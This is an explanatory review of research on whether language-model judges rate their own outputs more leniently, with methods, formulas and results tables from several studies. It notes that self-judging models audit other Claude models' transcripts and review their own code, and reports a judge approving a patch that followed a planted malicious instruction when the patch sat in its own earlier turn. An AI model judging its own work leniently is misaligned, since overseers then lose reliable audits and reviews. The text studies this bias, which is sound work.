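# Do language models judge their own outputs more leniently than other text, and how would one test it?

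## What the question asks, and how language models are used as judges

Researchers call a language model a judge when it scores, ranks, compares or reviews texts. These can be chat answers, summaries, computer programs or records of what another model did. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because no simple program can tell a good travel essay from a bad one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish the practice. The strongest judge in the study, OpenAI's GPT-4, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

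The author of a text is the model or person that produced it. The judge and the author are often the same model or closely related models, and such a judge may be more lenient with the text than it would be with another author's. This is hard to test because a judge can rate its own text highly for several reasons, some of them legitimate.

### Forms of judging

In single-text scoring, the judge reads one answer and gives it a number. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. To rank many models, an evaluator can sort their scores or compare every pair, but 10 models make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. Single scoring avoids these extra comparisons, but Zheng and colleagues expected the scores to miss small differences and to shift when the judge changes. Comparisons are central to collecting preferences for training, according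 to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while single scores matter where someone needs an absolute mark, as in grading a student's solution.

Some judges also use a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, each presented in two orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when given a correct solution. The Arena-Hard judge, a variant included in *JudgeBench* (2024), first writes its own answer to the question and then compares the two candidates. A candidate that resembles the judge's answer may then have an advantage, even if the judge wrote neither candidate.

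Rubric judging breaks the verdict into yes-or-no criteria, such as "contains no commas" or "tells the user to call an ambulance". HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 5,000 cases and 48,562 such criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that judges' bias towards their own outputs was much weaker with rubrics than with pairwise comparison, but about as strong as with single-text scoring.

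Finally, a judge can review work for faults. It may read a code change and decide whether to approve it, or read the transcript of another model's session and report any misconduct.

### Where models judge their own work

Leaderboards are the oldest use of language models as judges. The Arena-Hard test takes 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. According to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), GPT-4 compared each model's answer with a baseline answer from a different version of GPT-4. Even slight leniency can put models in the wrong order on a leaderboard. Pombal and colleagues estimate that self-preference shifts HealthBench scores by up to 10 points. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured an advantage of 6.7 percentage points for answers from the judge's own model family, meaning models from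 one developer or lineage that share training data or methods. That advantage is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of another leaderboard, AlpacaEval 2.0, but they only compared the sizes and did not re-run the leaderboard.

When a language model judges outputs during training, its verdict becomes the reward. *Open Rubric System* (2026), for example, has a judge compare pairs of answers criterion by criterion and uses the result in reinforcement learning. If the judge overlooks a fault that it shares with the model being trained, training rewards the fault, and the next model may commit it more often and overlook it more often. Pombal and colleagues warn of this feedback loop, as does Feng in *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, but neither measured it.

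Coding agents now write code changes and then review their own pull requests, which are proposals to merge those changes into shared code. The review is meant to catch bugs and security holes, so a lenient reviewer lets them through.

Safety audits are perhaps the most delicate use of model judges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions, in which one model probed Mythos 5.1 for misbehaviour and another scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. The earlier Claude Mythos 5 scored the transcripts, and it and a variant of it did the probing. Mythos 5 also reviewed a near-final draft of the alignment chapter, and another Claude model, Claude Opus 4.8, screened training episodes for cheating. Anthropic uses the audit scores mainly to compare models. If a judge were equally lenient to every Claude model,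 comparisons among them would stay roughly the same, but the absolute level of misconduct would look too low. If it were more lenient to its closest relatives, the comparisons would be distorted too.

Anthropic also searched its records for cases in which models under test had reached the open internet. It used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and reported no further incident as serious as the four it already knew of. The reliability of that finding depends partly on how well Claude judges transcripts of Claude.

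### Four questions

"Does the model go easy on itself?" covers at least four separate questions, each with its own experiment.

1. The blind question: does the judge favour its own text when nobody has told it who wrote what? This is blind judging, and the only possible cue is the text itself.
2. The label question: does it favour a text when the prompt states that the judge wrote it? Such a statement is an authorship label, and it may be true or false.
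3. The own-turn question: does it favour a text that appears in the conversation as something it said earlier? This is own-turn placement.
4. The relatives question: does it favour text by other members of its model family?

Suppose a medical report says that a drug reduced pain in patients under 60 and did nothing for older ones. Model M summarises it as "the drug reduced pain", leaving out the age limit. An unrelated model makes the same omission in its own words. When M isn't told who wrote the summaries, it gives each 5 out of 10. It also gives its own summary 5 whether the label says "you wrote this" or "another model wrote this". But when M writes the summary in a conversation and the experimenter asks in the next message how good it was, M gives it 8. M gives 6 to a summary by an older version of itself with the same omission.

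Someone who ran only the blind test or only the label test would report that M judges its own summaries the same way it judges others. Yet M would be a poor checker of its own summaries in ordinary use.

The scores are invented, but the pattern is realistic. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that merely labeling a text as the judge's own had little effect. Placing it in the judge's own earlier turn, however, made a judge in one setting five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. When Anthropic tried labels on Mythos 5.1, scores moved by 0.1 points out of ten. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that judges give higher ratings to models from their own family, and Awuni and colleagues found the same effect in a panel where no judge rated its own text.

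The answers can differ because the experiments vary different things. A label test shows the judge the same text under different labels, so the wording can't explain a difference in its judgments. The same is true of a placement test if the experimenter copies the text unchanged from one position to the other. A blind test compares different texts, so the wording may fully explain a difference. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues linked blind self-preference to models' ability to recognise their own writing, but a judge could also favour its own phrasing without recognising it.

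### Self-preference and leniency

Self-preference is any tendency of a judge to rate its own text above other text, whatever the cause. Leniency is a narrower case in which the judge holds its own text to a lower standard than other text of the same quality, for instance by overlooking a flaw it would flag elsewhere. Much of the confusion on this subject comes from studies that measure self-preference but report it as leniency.

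A model that writes better answers than its rival should prefer its own. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and its rival 50%, with independent errors. Only the stronger model is right on 40% of questions, and only the rival is right on 10%. When exactly one answer is correct, a flawless judge would therefore pick the stronger model's answer four times out of five. If the stronger model is itself the judge and chooses this way, it will look heavily biased in a table of wins even though it made no mistakes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, call this legitimate self-preference. They call self-preference "harmful" when the judge picks its own answer although the other is objectively better, which could more plainly be called undeserved self-preference.

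Taste is the more awkward case, because a judge can favor its own answers while applying the same standard to all of them. Suppose a developer has trained a model to open every answer with its caveats, and as a judge the model gives credit for early caveats in anyone's answer. It will rate its own answers above those of a blunter model, and perhaps higher than human readers would. Khullar and colleagues make a similar point when they note that developers build different normative preferences into their models. Such a judge still skews a leaderboard in its own favor. Hiding which model wrote each answer will not fix this, because the judge is responding to how the answers are written, but adding judges with other tastes might.

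A model can also be lenient toward its own outputs without visibly preferring them. A model that writes poorly and overlooks half of its own errors may still rank its outputs last because of the errors it does notice. How often a judge picks its own outputs is therefore not enough to establish leniency or rule it out.

### Severity, order and length

Judges differ in severity, which is how strict they are with all texts, whoever wrote them. To separate severity from self-preference, Pombal and colleagues divide a judge's rate of wrongful passes on its own text by its average rate on unrelated models' text. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of the criteria that its own answers fail, and 30% of those that other models' answers fail, gets a ratio of 1, which means no self-preference. A much stricter judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 3% of other models' gets a ratio of 2, which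 means it favors its own text. Severity has little effect on pairwise comparison, because even a harsh judge has one win to share between two texts, but the result still depends on the quality of the competing authors.

The order in which a judge sees two answers can also affect its verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers, and then showed every pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first 75% of the time. If an experimenter always put Claude-v1's own answer first, this preference for the first answer would look like strong self-preference.

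Those models are long obsolete, but the problem persists. In the four open-weight model families that Awuni and colleagues tested, swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts. Random variation alone cannot explain a rate that high. If a judge picks a given answer with probability *p* each time, independently of order, two verdicts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half.

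The usual remedy for order effects in pairwise comparisons is to run both orders and call the result a tie if they conflict. This removes the order effect, but it also hides any real preference the judge has for its own text in the pairs that become ties. Order can also affect rubric and scoring prompts. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges favour score options at particular positions in the list, and that a few random reorderings reduce the resulting error for most models.

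Many judges also reward length. To isolate this effect, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. A five-item answer thus became a ten-item answer with every point repeated. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. This matters for self-preference because a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will favour its own answers over shorter ones, but would favour any other author's long answers just as much.

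### The first measurement, in 2023

In the same 2023 paper, Zheng and colleagues made an early attempt to measure self-preference, which they called "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. They compared the win rates of six models under different judges with their win rates under human voters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. Later writers have often cited the paper as having documented the bias.

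The study's own conclusion was more cautious: the data were too limited, and the differences too small, to determine whether the models had a self-enhancement bias. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the judges that did favour their own also favoured those of some other models, as one would expect if their preferences simply differed from those of the human voters. Zheng and colleagues added that a controlled experiment would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

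## Comparing a judge with other judges on the same texts

The simplest measure of self-preference is the average score a judge gives its own texts minus the average score it gives other authors' texts. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, object that this gap mixes bias with quality. Scores from other judges on the same texts help separate the two, which more scores from the same judge would not do. The usual way to get them is a crossed design, in which every judge rates every author's texts and the same models serve as both judges and authors.

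### Quality, generosity and self-bonus

Suppose each score is a sum of three parts:

score = quality of the author's texts + generosity of the judge + self-bonus

The self-bonus counts only when the judge wrote the text, and generosity is severity with the sign reversed. Take three models, A, B and C. Their texts are worth 7, 6 and 5 points. As judges, their generosity is +1, 0 and −1, and each has a self-bonus of 0.5. Crossing them gives these scores:

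| Judge | A's texts | B's texts | C's texts | Raw gap, own minus others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 |
| B | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | +0.5 |
| C | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | −1.0 |

All three judges add the same half point when scoring their own texts, yet the raw gap makes A look badly biased and C look self-critical. A judge's generosity raises all its scores equally, so it cancels out of the gap, but differences in text quality remain. A's gap is its 0.5-point bonus plus the 1.5 points by which its texts beat the average of the other two.

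Reading down a column instead of along a row compares different judges on the same texts, so text quality no longer affects the comparison, but the judges' generosity does again. A scores its own texts 2.0 points above the average of the other two judges, and C scores its own 1.0 below. (These match the raw gaps only because the better writers in this example are also the more generous judges, by equal steps.) In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 12 models that answered 420 questions they had written themselves. Most models rated their own answers higher than their peers did, but the researchers warn that the gap can't separate severity from stylistic preference or self-recognition. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark with known answers, peer scores had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for self-scores. This difference may not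 reflect bias either, since each peer score averages eleven judges and each self-score comes from one.

Removing both quality and generosity takes four cells of the table. With the judge written first and the author second:

(AA − BA) − (AB − BB) = (8.5 − 7.0) − (7.0 − 6.5) = 1.0

Each bracket compares two judges on the same author's texts, so text quality cancels within it. Both brackets contain the same difference in the judges' generosity, so subtracting one from the other removes it. This leaves A's bonus plus B's bonus, which is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. With two models, one can find only this sum, which would also be 1.0 if A had a bonus of 1.0 and B had none. With a third model, C, one can solve for each bonus. Adding the two contrasts that involve A, subtracting the contrast between B and C, and halving the result gives A's bonus.

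In pairwise comparison, a judge's overall generosity doesn't affect the result, so the column comparison is enough. Awuni and colleagues show that using the row instead confounds bias with writing ability. Along the rows of their four-family panel, Qwen looked heavily biased towards its own family (+0.160) and Yi looked neutral (−0.004), but the row figures had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' writing ability. Down the columns, Qwen and Yi both showed a bias of +0.076.

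The additive model's weak point is its assumption that all judges respond equally to quality. Suppose that no judge has a self-bonus, that A judges as before, and that C gives every text a 5. The contrast between A and C is then (8 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 2.0, even though neither judge favors its own texts. In general, the contrast includes the difference in the two judges' sensitivity to quality, multiplied by the difference in the quality of their texts. Strong models often write better and are more sensitive to quality, so the error will tend to look like self-preference. Two of the ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) barely varied their scores. An additive model fitted to all ten gave a self-bonus of 0.181 points on a seven-point scale, which fell to 0.003 without those two.

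### Eight models ranking medical answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) used a crossed design with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to the OpenEvidence platform. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, which it saw together, in random order and without names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the answers from best to worst with no ties. The ranking didn't have to follow the scores.

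The second task was a simulated consultation. Each model played the physician in 200 teaching cases, and a Mistral model not otherwise used in the study played the patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The study includes 13,760 judgments in total, counting those from two smaller side experiments.

Write *r*(*k*, *j*) for the rank that judge *k* gives to model *j*'s answer, where 1 is best, and *s*(*k*, *j*) for the average of its five scores. The study has three measures of self-preference for model *j*:

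- Answer Rank Bias = average of *r*(*k*, *j*) over the seven outside judges − *r*(*j*, *j*)
- Answer Score Bias = *s*(*j*, *j*) − average of *s*(*k*, *j*) over the seven outside judges
- Own-Answer Win Rate = share of the seven rival answers that judge *j* ranks below its own

Answer Rank Bias is the main one. A value of +2 means that a model put its own answer two places closer to the top than the outside judges put that same answer. These are the results on the physicians' questions, averaged over all 620:

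| Model | Mean rank from all eight judges | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-Answer Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
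| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The pooled Answer Rank Bias was +1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and it was positive for all eight judges. Sol's was the largest. Its win rate implies that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other seven judges ranked the same answers at about 4.7.

The three measures give very different results for individual models, and the additive model explains most of the differences. Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the outside judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A harsh scorer with a strong preference for its own work would produce this pattern, because the judge's generosity affects Answer Score Bias but not a strict ranking. Opus won 99.4% of its own comparisons, but the other judges also put its answers near the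 top, so most of that win rate reflects quality.

Rank bias was smaller in the consultations, at +0.57 at two turns, +0.53 at four, +0.62 at six and +0.61 at eight, with no clear trend (*p* = 0.17). Qwen 3.5 122B shows why it matters to compare judges on the same texts. Its conversations ranked first of the eight at two turns and last at eight turns, and the win rate it gave them fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Its rank bias was positive throughout, at +0.62 at the start and +0.41 at the end, so win rates alone would have wrongly suggested that it had lost its self-preference.

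To check whether the five criteria caused the bias, Ansari and colleagues also had the judges rank the answers to 100 questions on overall quality alone. The pooled bias was +1.26. Seven judges still clearly favoured their own answers. The eighth, Qwen 3.8 27B, had an estimated bias of +0.16, and its true bias could well be zero.

For another 200 questions, the researchers labelled every answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The pooled bias fell from +1.24 to +1.15, a change of −0.094 places (95% confidence interval −0.148 to −0.040). Among the individual judges, only Opus's drop of 0.11 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. So the judges didn't need names to favour their own answers. The result is harder to interpret as a test of authorship labels, because a model's name identifies an answer as the judge's own only if the judge recognises that name as its own.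 The labels also named seven rivals, whose reputations may have affected the judgements.

Each model answered each question once, and each judge ranked each set of answers once. The narrow confidence intervals therefore reflect variation between questions and give little indication of how the results would change with new answers or a second round of judging. Physicians had not finished their own blind review of the answers, so it is still unclear whether Sol's high ranking of its own answers or the panel's lower ranking is closer to what a doctor would think.

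### Testing the rank measure

Ranks are relative, so a judge that moves its own answer up must move others down, which inflates Answer Rank Bias. Suppose every judge raises its own answer by *x* places. The other seven answers then fall by *x* places in total, or *x*/7 each on average. Each answer therefore rises *x* places in its author's ranking and falls *x*/7 places in the average outside judge's ranking, so Answer Rank Bias is *x* + *x*/7 = 8*x*/7. Dividing by 8/7 to correct for this reduces the pooled +1.22 to about +1.07.

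The same happens in any contest with a fixed number of wins. With four families the factor is 4/3, so the advantage of 6.7 percentage points that Awuni and colleagues report means that the family's own judge lifts its result by about 5 points. The 6.7 points correctly measure how much the result changes when the judge is swapped, which may be what the owner of a leaderboard wants to know. Scores don't have this problem, because a judge can raise one without changing the others.

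The correction holds for the pooled figure but only approximately for single judges. A rival's self-preference lowers an answer's rank only when the rival moves its own answer from below that answer to above it, which will happen more often to answers near the top than to answers at the bottom.

There is also less in the pooled figure than it seems. Since all eight judges hand out the ranks 1 to 8, and all eight are also authors, the pooled Answer Rank Bias depends on nothing except the average rank *R* that judges give their own answers:

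pooled Answer Rank Bias = (8/7) × (4.5 − *R*)

The eight win rates in the table average 65.2%, so *R* is about 3.43 and the formula gives 1.22. The pooled rank bias is therefore the average win rate in different units. Ansari and colleagues introduced the measure because win rates mix bias with quality, which is true for a single judge. But when every author is also a judge, the good writers' advantage and the bad writers' disadvantage cancel out, so the average win rate works just as well.

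Opus's rank bias was 0.97, close to the highest it could have been. The outside judges already gave its answers an average rank of 2.0, so its bias could not exceed 1.0. Opus's bias is only the fourth largest, which the study takes as a sign that self-preference doesn't follow quality, but that ranking should be read with care because of this limit.

Random error can look like self-preference when a judge's own answers rank near the bottom. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. If the other judges all ranked its answers last, its Answer Rank Bias would be +3.5 with no self-preference. The two Qwen models wrote the lowest-ranked answers and may well be the least reliable judges. The outside judges put Qwen 3.8 27B's answers at about 7.0 and Qwen 3.5 122B's at about 6.6, while the models themselves put them at about 6.7 and 5.9. A modest amount of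 random error would produce shifts of that size. The Qwen results are therefore probably the study's least secure evidence that weak writers favour themselves too, although the study presents them as its clearest.

Noise can't explain the results for the other six judges. The outside judges placed these six models' answers near or above the middle of the list, so random judging would have moved them up by at most 0.2 places and would have moved several of them down. Each of the six placed its own answers at least 0.65 places higher than the outside judges did.

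One of the seven outside judges is always a close relative of the author, which matters if relatives favour each other. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each author's own verdict, but combined with the +1.22, it implies that a model ranks its own answer roughly 1.4 places higher than judges from other families do, and its sibling's answer roughly 1.2 places higher. If so, much of what the study measures as self-preference is a preference for the family.

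### Using human scores as the reference

A panel of outside models can share a prejudice, in which case agreement among its members proves little. *Play Favorites*, by Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, uses people instead. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families each responded to 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 responses. Three trained annotators rated every response on six dimensions, such as helpfulness and faithfulness to the source, and the same nine models then rated them as judges. The analysis is a regression:

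judge's score = constant for the judge + slope × human score + self-bonus + family bonus

The model also includes an adjustment for each dimension. The constant accounts for a judge's generosity. The slope lets each judge respond more or less strongly to quality, which corrects the weakness of the simple additive model. In an example from the paper, a judge with a slope of 0.8 and a self-bonus of 0.25 scores two responses that people rate at 0.5. It gives its own response 0.65 and the other 0.40.

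GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-bonuses, while two older Claude models had almost none. Llama 3 8B had a clearly negative one, mostly because it rated its own faithfulness lower than people did. The effects were small, around 0.02, with nearly all average scores between 0.90 and 1.0. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also only about 0.02 apart. Controlling for length barely changed the estimates.

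The difficulty is that the human scores are noisy. Agreement between the annotators, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raw agreement was 81%, but that is easy to reach when almost everything gets top marks. Noise in the human scores can make an unbiased judge appear to favor its own responses. Suppose a judge has no bias and perfect discernment, its own responses are really 0.04 better than the others, and half of the variation in the human scores for each author's responses is noise. The regression then shrinks the slope to 0.5, attributes half of the 0.04 to human-measured quality, and counts the other 0.02 as self-bonus. This false self-bonus is as large as the effects in the study.

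The results partly fit this explanation, since two strong models had positive bonuses and a weak one had a negative bonus. GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't fit, because it is a weaker model but had a positive bonus. Replacing the human scores with averages from other models gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, though those averages are noisy too.

A test can also use both human preferences and unrelated judges as baselines. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. They measured how much more often a judge preferred a related model's response than people did, then subtracted the same excess for unrelated judges, so that a response that models in general overrate would not count as self-preference. The difference was still positive for nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model.

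The same double subtraction doesn't always show self-preference. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), three models answered the same questions, and judges from the three families differed from people and from outside judges by +0.028, −0.035 and −0.008 standard deviations on their own family's answers. None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. Self-preference is common in crossed comparisons, but one can't assume it for every judge on every task.

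### Twelve models describing photographs

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, applied a crossed design to models that can read images. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. All twelve then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions as references and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

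Philautia-Eval averages the scores into a table of 12 authors by 12 judges. It first rescales each judge's scores to the same mean and spread, which removes differences in how generous the judges are and how much of the scale they use. It then does the same to the twelve scores each author received, which removes differences in caption quality. A model's "philautia score", after the Greek for self-love, is the resulting value in the cell where it judges itself. It measures how far the model's rating of its own captions stands out from the ratings all twelve judges gave them.

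All twelve self-scores were positive, both with and without the human captions. If the models had no self-preference and the twelve signs were independent, this would happen once in 4,096 tries. This is strong evidence that self-preference exists among these models.

The sizes of the scores are much less informative. With human captions available, they ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, but each score is measured relative to how much the judges' ratings of that model's captions vary. If eleven judges agree closely, a tiny deviation by the twelfth produces a very large score, up to a ceiling of about 3.3 for twelve judges. Conversely, one judge that disagrees sharply with the rest can lower the score. An older model, LLaVA-1.5, rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions very low, which widened the spread. Without that judge, Qwen's score rises from 0.49 to 0.934. The results therefore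 don't show that InternVL is six times as biased as Qwen.

For the same reason, it is hard to tell what effect the human captions had. GPT-4o's score was lower with them (0.55 against 1.08), as one would expect, but the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.64 against 1.84) and Molmo, an open-weight model (2.62 against 0.86), were higher.

Koyama and colleagues also combined five of the models into one judge, with weights fitted to human ratings. On the same scale, the combined judge's score for InternVL's captions was 0.34, compared with 3.03 from InternVL itself. The combined judge agreed with human ratings about as well as the best single judge did. Combining judges thus reduces the preference, whatever causes it.

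### Taste that shapes both writing and judging

Comparing judges on the same text rules out the explanation that a judge scored its own text higher because the text was better by a standard all the judges share. The judges may still have different standards, and each model may write to its own.

The same table of scores could arise without any self-bonus. For example, A might always list its sources, B always open with a short summary, and C always end with a worked example. If each judge adds half a point to any text with the feature it uses itself, whoever wrote the text, and ignores the other two features, all nine scores are identical to those above, and every contrast that gave 1.0 does so again. No statistical treatment of those scores can tell the two cases apart, and more judges or more questions would only make the scores more precise.

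*Play Favorites* acknowledges a version of this problem. Its regression assumes that, apart from self-preference, judges and people have the same preferences about things like length and style. A judge that writes long responses and likes them more than people do would therefore appear to favour itself. If a judge with the same taste wrote short responses, it could inflate their scores without being detected.

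In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, even after adjusting for who wrote it. This matters for self-preference only if the GPT judges reward length, or some other trait of GPT answers, more than the other judges do. Removing the five criteria doesn't settle whether they do, because judges still have their own preferences without them. Ansari and colleagues therefore describe their effect as an affinity for a model's own output, and suggest shared style or preferred kinds of evidence as possible causes.

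A shared blind spot can have the same effect as a shared taste. In one photograph from the captioning study, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook pieces of wood for beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges scored the caption below their usual level, while Gemini gave it full marks. Gemini may have been lenient with its own mistake, or it may have seen beehives again when judging, in which case it would have given full marks to any writer who made the same mistake. Showing Gemini another model's caption with the same mistake would test which explanation is right.

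## Tasks with checkable answers: deserved and undeserved self-preference

For some tasks, a program can check which answer is right, so the experimenter doesn't need to compare the judge's preferences with anyone else's. The program compares a maths answer with the known solution, compares a multiple-choice answer with the key, and runs submitted code on a set of tests. The experimenter shows a judge its own answer next to another model's and selects the pairs in which exactly one answer is right. In those pairs, the judge's vote for its own answer is deserved if that answer is right and undeserved if it is wrong.

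When both answers are right or both are wrong, the program can't rank them, and a judge may reasonably choose the clearer one. The program also checks only the final number or the test results, while a judge reads the working too. Still, few people would call a wrong solution better than a right one because it was neatly set out.

### How the errors add up

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split a judge's bias into two kinds of error. Three quantities are needed:

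- *a*, the accuracy: how often the judge's answer really is the better one
- *D*, the deserved rate: how often the judge votes for itself when its answer is better
- *U*, the undeserved rate: how often it votes for itself when its answer is worse

The judge votes for itself in a share *aD* + (1 − *a*)*U* of all pairs. A flawless judge would do so in a share *a*. The bias is the difference:

bias = *aD* + (1 − *a*)*U* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*U* − *a*(1 − *D*)

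The first term is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second is the share in which it wrongly picks the other answer. Suppose accuracy is 0.6, the deserved rate is 0.9 and the undeserved rate is 0.5. Out of 100 pairs, the judge has the better answer in 60 and picks its own in 54 of them. It has the worse answer in the other 40 and picks its own in 20 of them. It therefore picks its own answer 74 times, although that answer is better only 60 times. The bias is 0.14, which is the first term (0.20) minus the second (0.06).

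A judge can have zero bias and still judge badly, because the two terms can cancel. A judge with an accuracy of 0.9 that votes for itself 90% of the time, whichever answer is right, has a bias of zero even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge that tosses a coin has a bias of 0.5 − *a*, so it seems to favour itself if it writes worse than its opponent, as with random rankings.

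Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on the undeserved rate. This rate also needs a baseline, because the coin-tosser has an undeserved rate of 50% regardless of whose answer is whose. As the baseline, they use the same judge's votes for another model's wrong answers.

### Eleven judges on maths, facts and code

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues ran the largest early experiment of this kind. The eleven judges were open-weight models from 2024, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The questions came from MATH500 (500 competition problems), MMLU (a sample of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge) and MBPP+ (short Python exercises). The prompts didn't identify which model wrote each answer. Each judge compared every pair in both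 orders and could declare a tie.

Models that were more accurate on a task were also more accurate as judges, with correlations of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. They also voted for themselves more often, and most of those votes were deserved. For six of the judges, the table gives the deserved share (the percentage of a judge's votes for itself that were right) and the undeserved rate, both averaged over the seven opponents.

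| Judge | Deserved share: MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ | Undeserved rate: MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 33% | 53% | 33% | 30% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 61% | 49% | 30% | 48% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97% | 89% | 81% | 34% | 73% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 81% | 69% | 87% | 64% | 47% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 69% | 77% | 57% | 64% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 84% | 85% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

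The deserved share differs from the deserved rate *D*. In the worked example above, *D* is 90%, but only 54 of the judge's 74 votes for itself were deserved, a share of 73%. A judge that always voted for itself would have a deserved share equal to its accuracy, so a strong model can reach a high share against weak opponents without judging at all. Against GPT-4o, the strongest opponent, only 45% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself on MMLU were deserved, and 40% on MBPP+. The finding that self-votes are mostly deserved holds for these judges against these opponents, but would hold less well on a leaderboard where the top models are close together.

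The undeserved rate is the more worrying result because it tended to be higher for more capable models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, in that these models are more confident in their own answers, including the wrong ones. They point out that Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 86% of the MATH500 pairs where it was wrong and its opponent was right, but in only 55% of pairs overall. That comparison is not quite fair, since the 55% includes all the pairs in which both answers were right and a tie was the natural verdict.

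The 86% figure is also less reliable than it looks. It is an unweighted average of seven rates, which were 100% against five opponents, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. Some of these rates rest on few cases, because weak opponents are rarely right where Qwen2.5-72B is wrong. Against Mistral-7B, the judge was correct in 98.8% of the pairs with exactly one right answer, and there were at most 500 such pairs, so it made at most six mistakes. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced the experiment, they had only 20 wrong answers from this judge on MATH500, and pooling them gave an undeserved rate of 54%. The rise with ability is also clearer on MMLU than on MATH500, where it comes largely from the Qwen models and the four Llama judges stayed between 30% and 39%.

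Besides overconfidence, the rise could reflect which questions a strong model still gets wrong. Many will be ones where it holds a firm misconception. It may repeat the error when judging, as Gemini did with the beehives, and would then favour any text that makes the same one.

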